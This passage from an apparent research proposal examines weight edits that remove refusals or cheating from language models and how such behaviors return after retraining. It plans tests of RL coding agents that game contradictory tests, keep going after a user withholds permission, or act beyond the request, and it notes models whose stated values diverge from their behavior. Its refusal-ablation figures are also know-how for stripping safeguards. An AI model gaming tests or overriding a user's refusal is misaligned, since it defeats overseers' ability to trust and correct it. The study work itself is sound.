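Here, a sets how much of the direction to remove. The average refusal rate fell from 90% to 6%. After 1,024 steps of SFT on general instructions, of which only about 0.1% were refusals, the rate rose back to 61%. The training had restored just 0.4% of what the edit removed, so the models had recovered the behavior in some other way. After a round of RLHF on different data, however, the refusal rate stayed at 7%, so the return depends on what the later training rewards.

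Editing a particular module doesn't necessarily remove information permanently. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) removed a memorized secret from a small test model by editing the value matrix, the feed-forward block, both, or the embedding. In every case, training on the secret again brought it back within one to three steps.

A disposition can change just as easily. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for choosing ships' crews. When the model then learned the task from 8,192 examples that fitted both the charter and profit-seeking, it followed the charter in 90% of the cases where the two conflicted. When 164 of those examples favored profit over the charter, it followed the charter in only 13%. Both versions described and endorsed the charter about equally in conversation. An experimenter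 therefore has to watch what a mixed model does, because asking it about its motives could miss a reversal in its behavior.

How the developer suppresses a behavior also affects how long the suppression lasts. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught models to follow hints that pointed to wrong answers, then tried to remove the habit. SFT lowered the rate from 70% to 6% in one 20-billion-parameter model. However, further training often revived habits that SFT had suppressed. Their method uses RL and starts some attempts partway through a bad answer, so that the model learns to recover. It lowered the rate to 2% in the same model and was the most durable method in most of their settings. Restoring weights gives a model no practice at recovering, so the suppression it produces may be less durable.

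None of these studies reset RL-trained weights to their earlier values, and doing so could give different results. Resetting all the weights removes everything RL taught, so relearning should take as long as it did the first time. Resetting only some leaves other changed weights in place, and these could speed up relearning. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) measured a similar effect in networks that had learned an artificial grammar. After moderate fine-tuning had suppressed some of the rules, the networks relearned most of them much faster than an untrained network could learn them, but this advantage disappeared after long fine-tuning. Relearning speed is therefore a good test of how much of a tendency remains.

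### An experiment with eight groups of weights

Open models make an experiment on these questions feasible. A suitable base model would be CWM-SFT, the 64-layer checkpoint from which Zheng and colleagues trained their coding agents. The other endpoint would be an agent trained from it by RL. The experimenter would divide the network into four blocks of 16 layers and split each block into its attention and feed-forward matrices, giving eight groups. Inserting each group's update into the base model, and separately removing it from the agent, would give 16 mixed models. The two originals and four uniform mixtures, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, would bring the total to 22. At 770 episodes per model, one set of tasks would take 16,940 episodes.

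Several uniform mixtures are necessary because behavior may not change steadily between the two ends. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) found that a Qwen model trained on an intermediate mixture of cheating and ordinary examples chose exploits more often than one trained on the full dose of cheating examples. The paper mixed training data rather than weights, but an intermediate α could have the same effect.

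| What to measure | Task | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Programming tasks with correct tests | Tasks solved |
| Cheating | The same tasks with contradictory tests | Tests passed |
| Useful persistence | Tasks in which a first attempt often fails | Further attempts before giving up |
| Excessive persistence | Tasks in which the user refuses permission partway | Attempts after the refusal |
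| Unrequested actions | Tasks with a tempting extra step | Changes outside the request |
| Reward-seeking | Contrasting beliefs about the grader and user | Size of the gap |

The reward-seeking test would be practical only for the few most promising mixtures, because each model needs four rounds of fine-tuning to test one behavior with two pairs of parties (one with the grader and one without).

The next table shows invented results for removing one group. The uniform column gives the cheating rate of a uniform mixture that solves the same share of tasks, assuming both change linearly with α.

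| Result | Tasks solved | Cheating | Cheating, uniform mixture | Cheating when a prompt invites it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 10% | – | 30% |
| RL agent | 60% | 50% | – | 80% |
| Separable disposition | 58% | 20% | 46% | 35% |
| Hidden disposition | 58% | 20% | 46% | 78% |
| Shared weights | 48% | 25% | 26% | 50% |
| General damage | 25% | 4% | none as weak | 6% |

In the separable case, the model cheats far less than the equally skilled uniform mixture, even when a prompt invites cheating. In the hidden case, it cheats just as rarely by default, but the prompt brings back nearly all of the cheating. With shared weights, choosing a group of weights works no better than scaling down the whole update. The damaged model cheats least, but only because it can hardly program, and it solves fewer tasks than the base model.

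The most convincing result would be that removing one group lowers cheating without reducing skill, while removing another lowers skill without reducing cheating. The difference then couldn't be explained by one behavior being more fragile than the other. Comparing cheating with excessive persistence in the same way would show whether there is a single agentic tendency or several. If no single removal has any effect, the experimenter should remove the groups in pairs. Even then, a negative result would apply only to these eight groups, since a disposition could occupy a few directions within all of them.

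Any mixture that passes should then go through two rounds of retraining, as in the work of He and colleagues: one on a small set of examples of the unwanted behavior, and one on unrelated reasoning problems. The base model and the equally skilled uniform mixture would get the same training. If the selected mixture starts cheating again no sooner than the base model, removing the group erased most of what RL had added. If it starts much sooner, the remaining weights still hold part of the tendency. For the removed group's update Δ_g, the experimenter can also calculate how much of it the retraining rebuilt:

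share rebuilt = (θ_after − θ_before) · Δ_g / ‖Δ_g‖²

Here θ_before and θ_after are the weights before and after the retraining. The dot multiplies the two sets of changes weight by weight and adds up the products. A value near 1 would mean that the tendency returned through the same pattern of weight changes that RL first made, while a value near 0, with the cheating back at its old rate, would mean that the model can produce the behavior without those weights.
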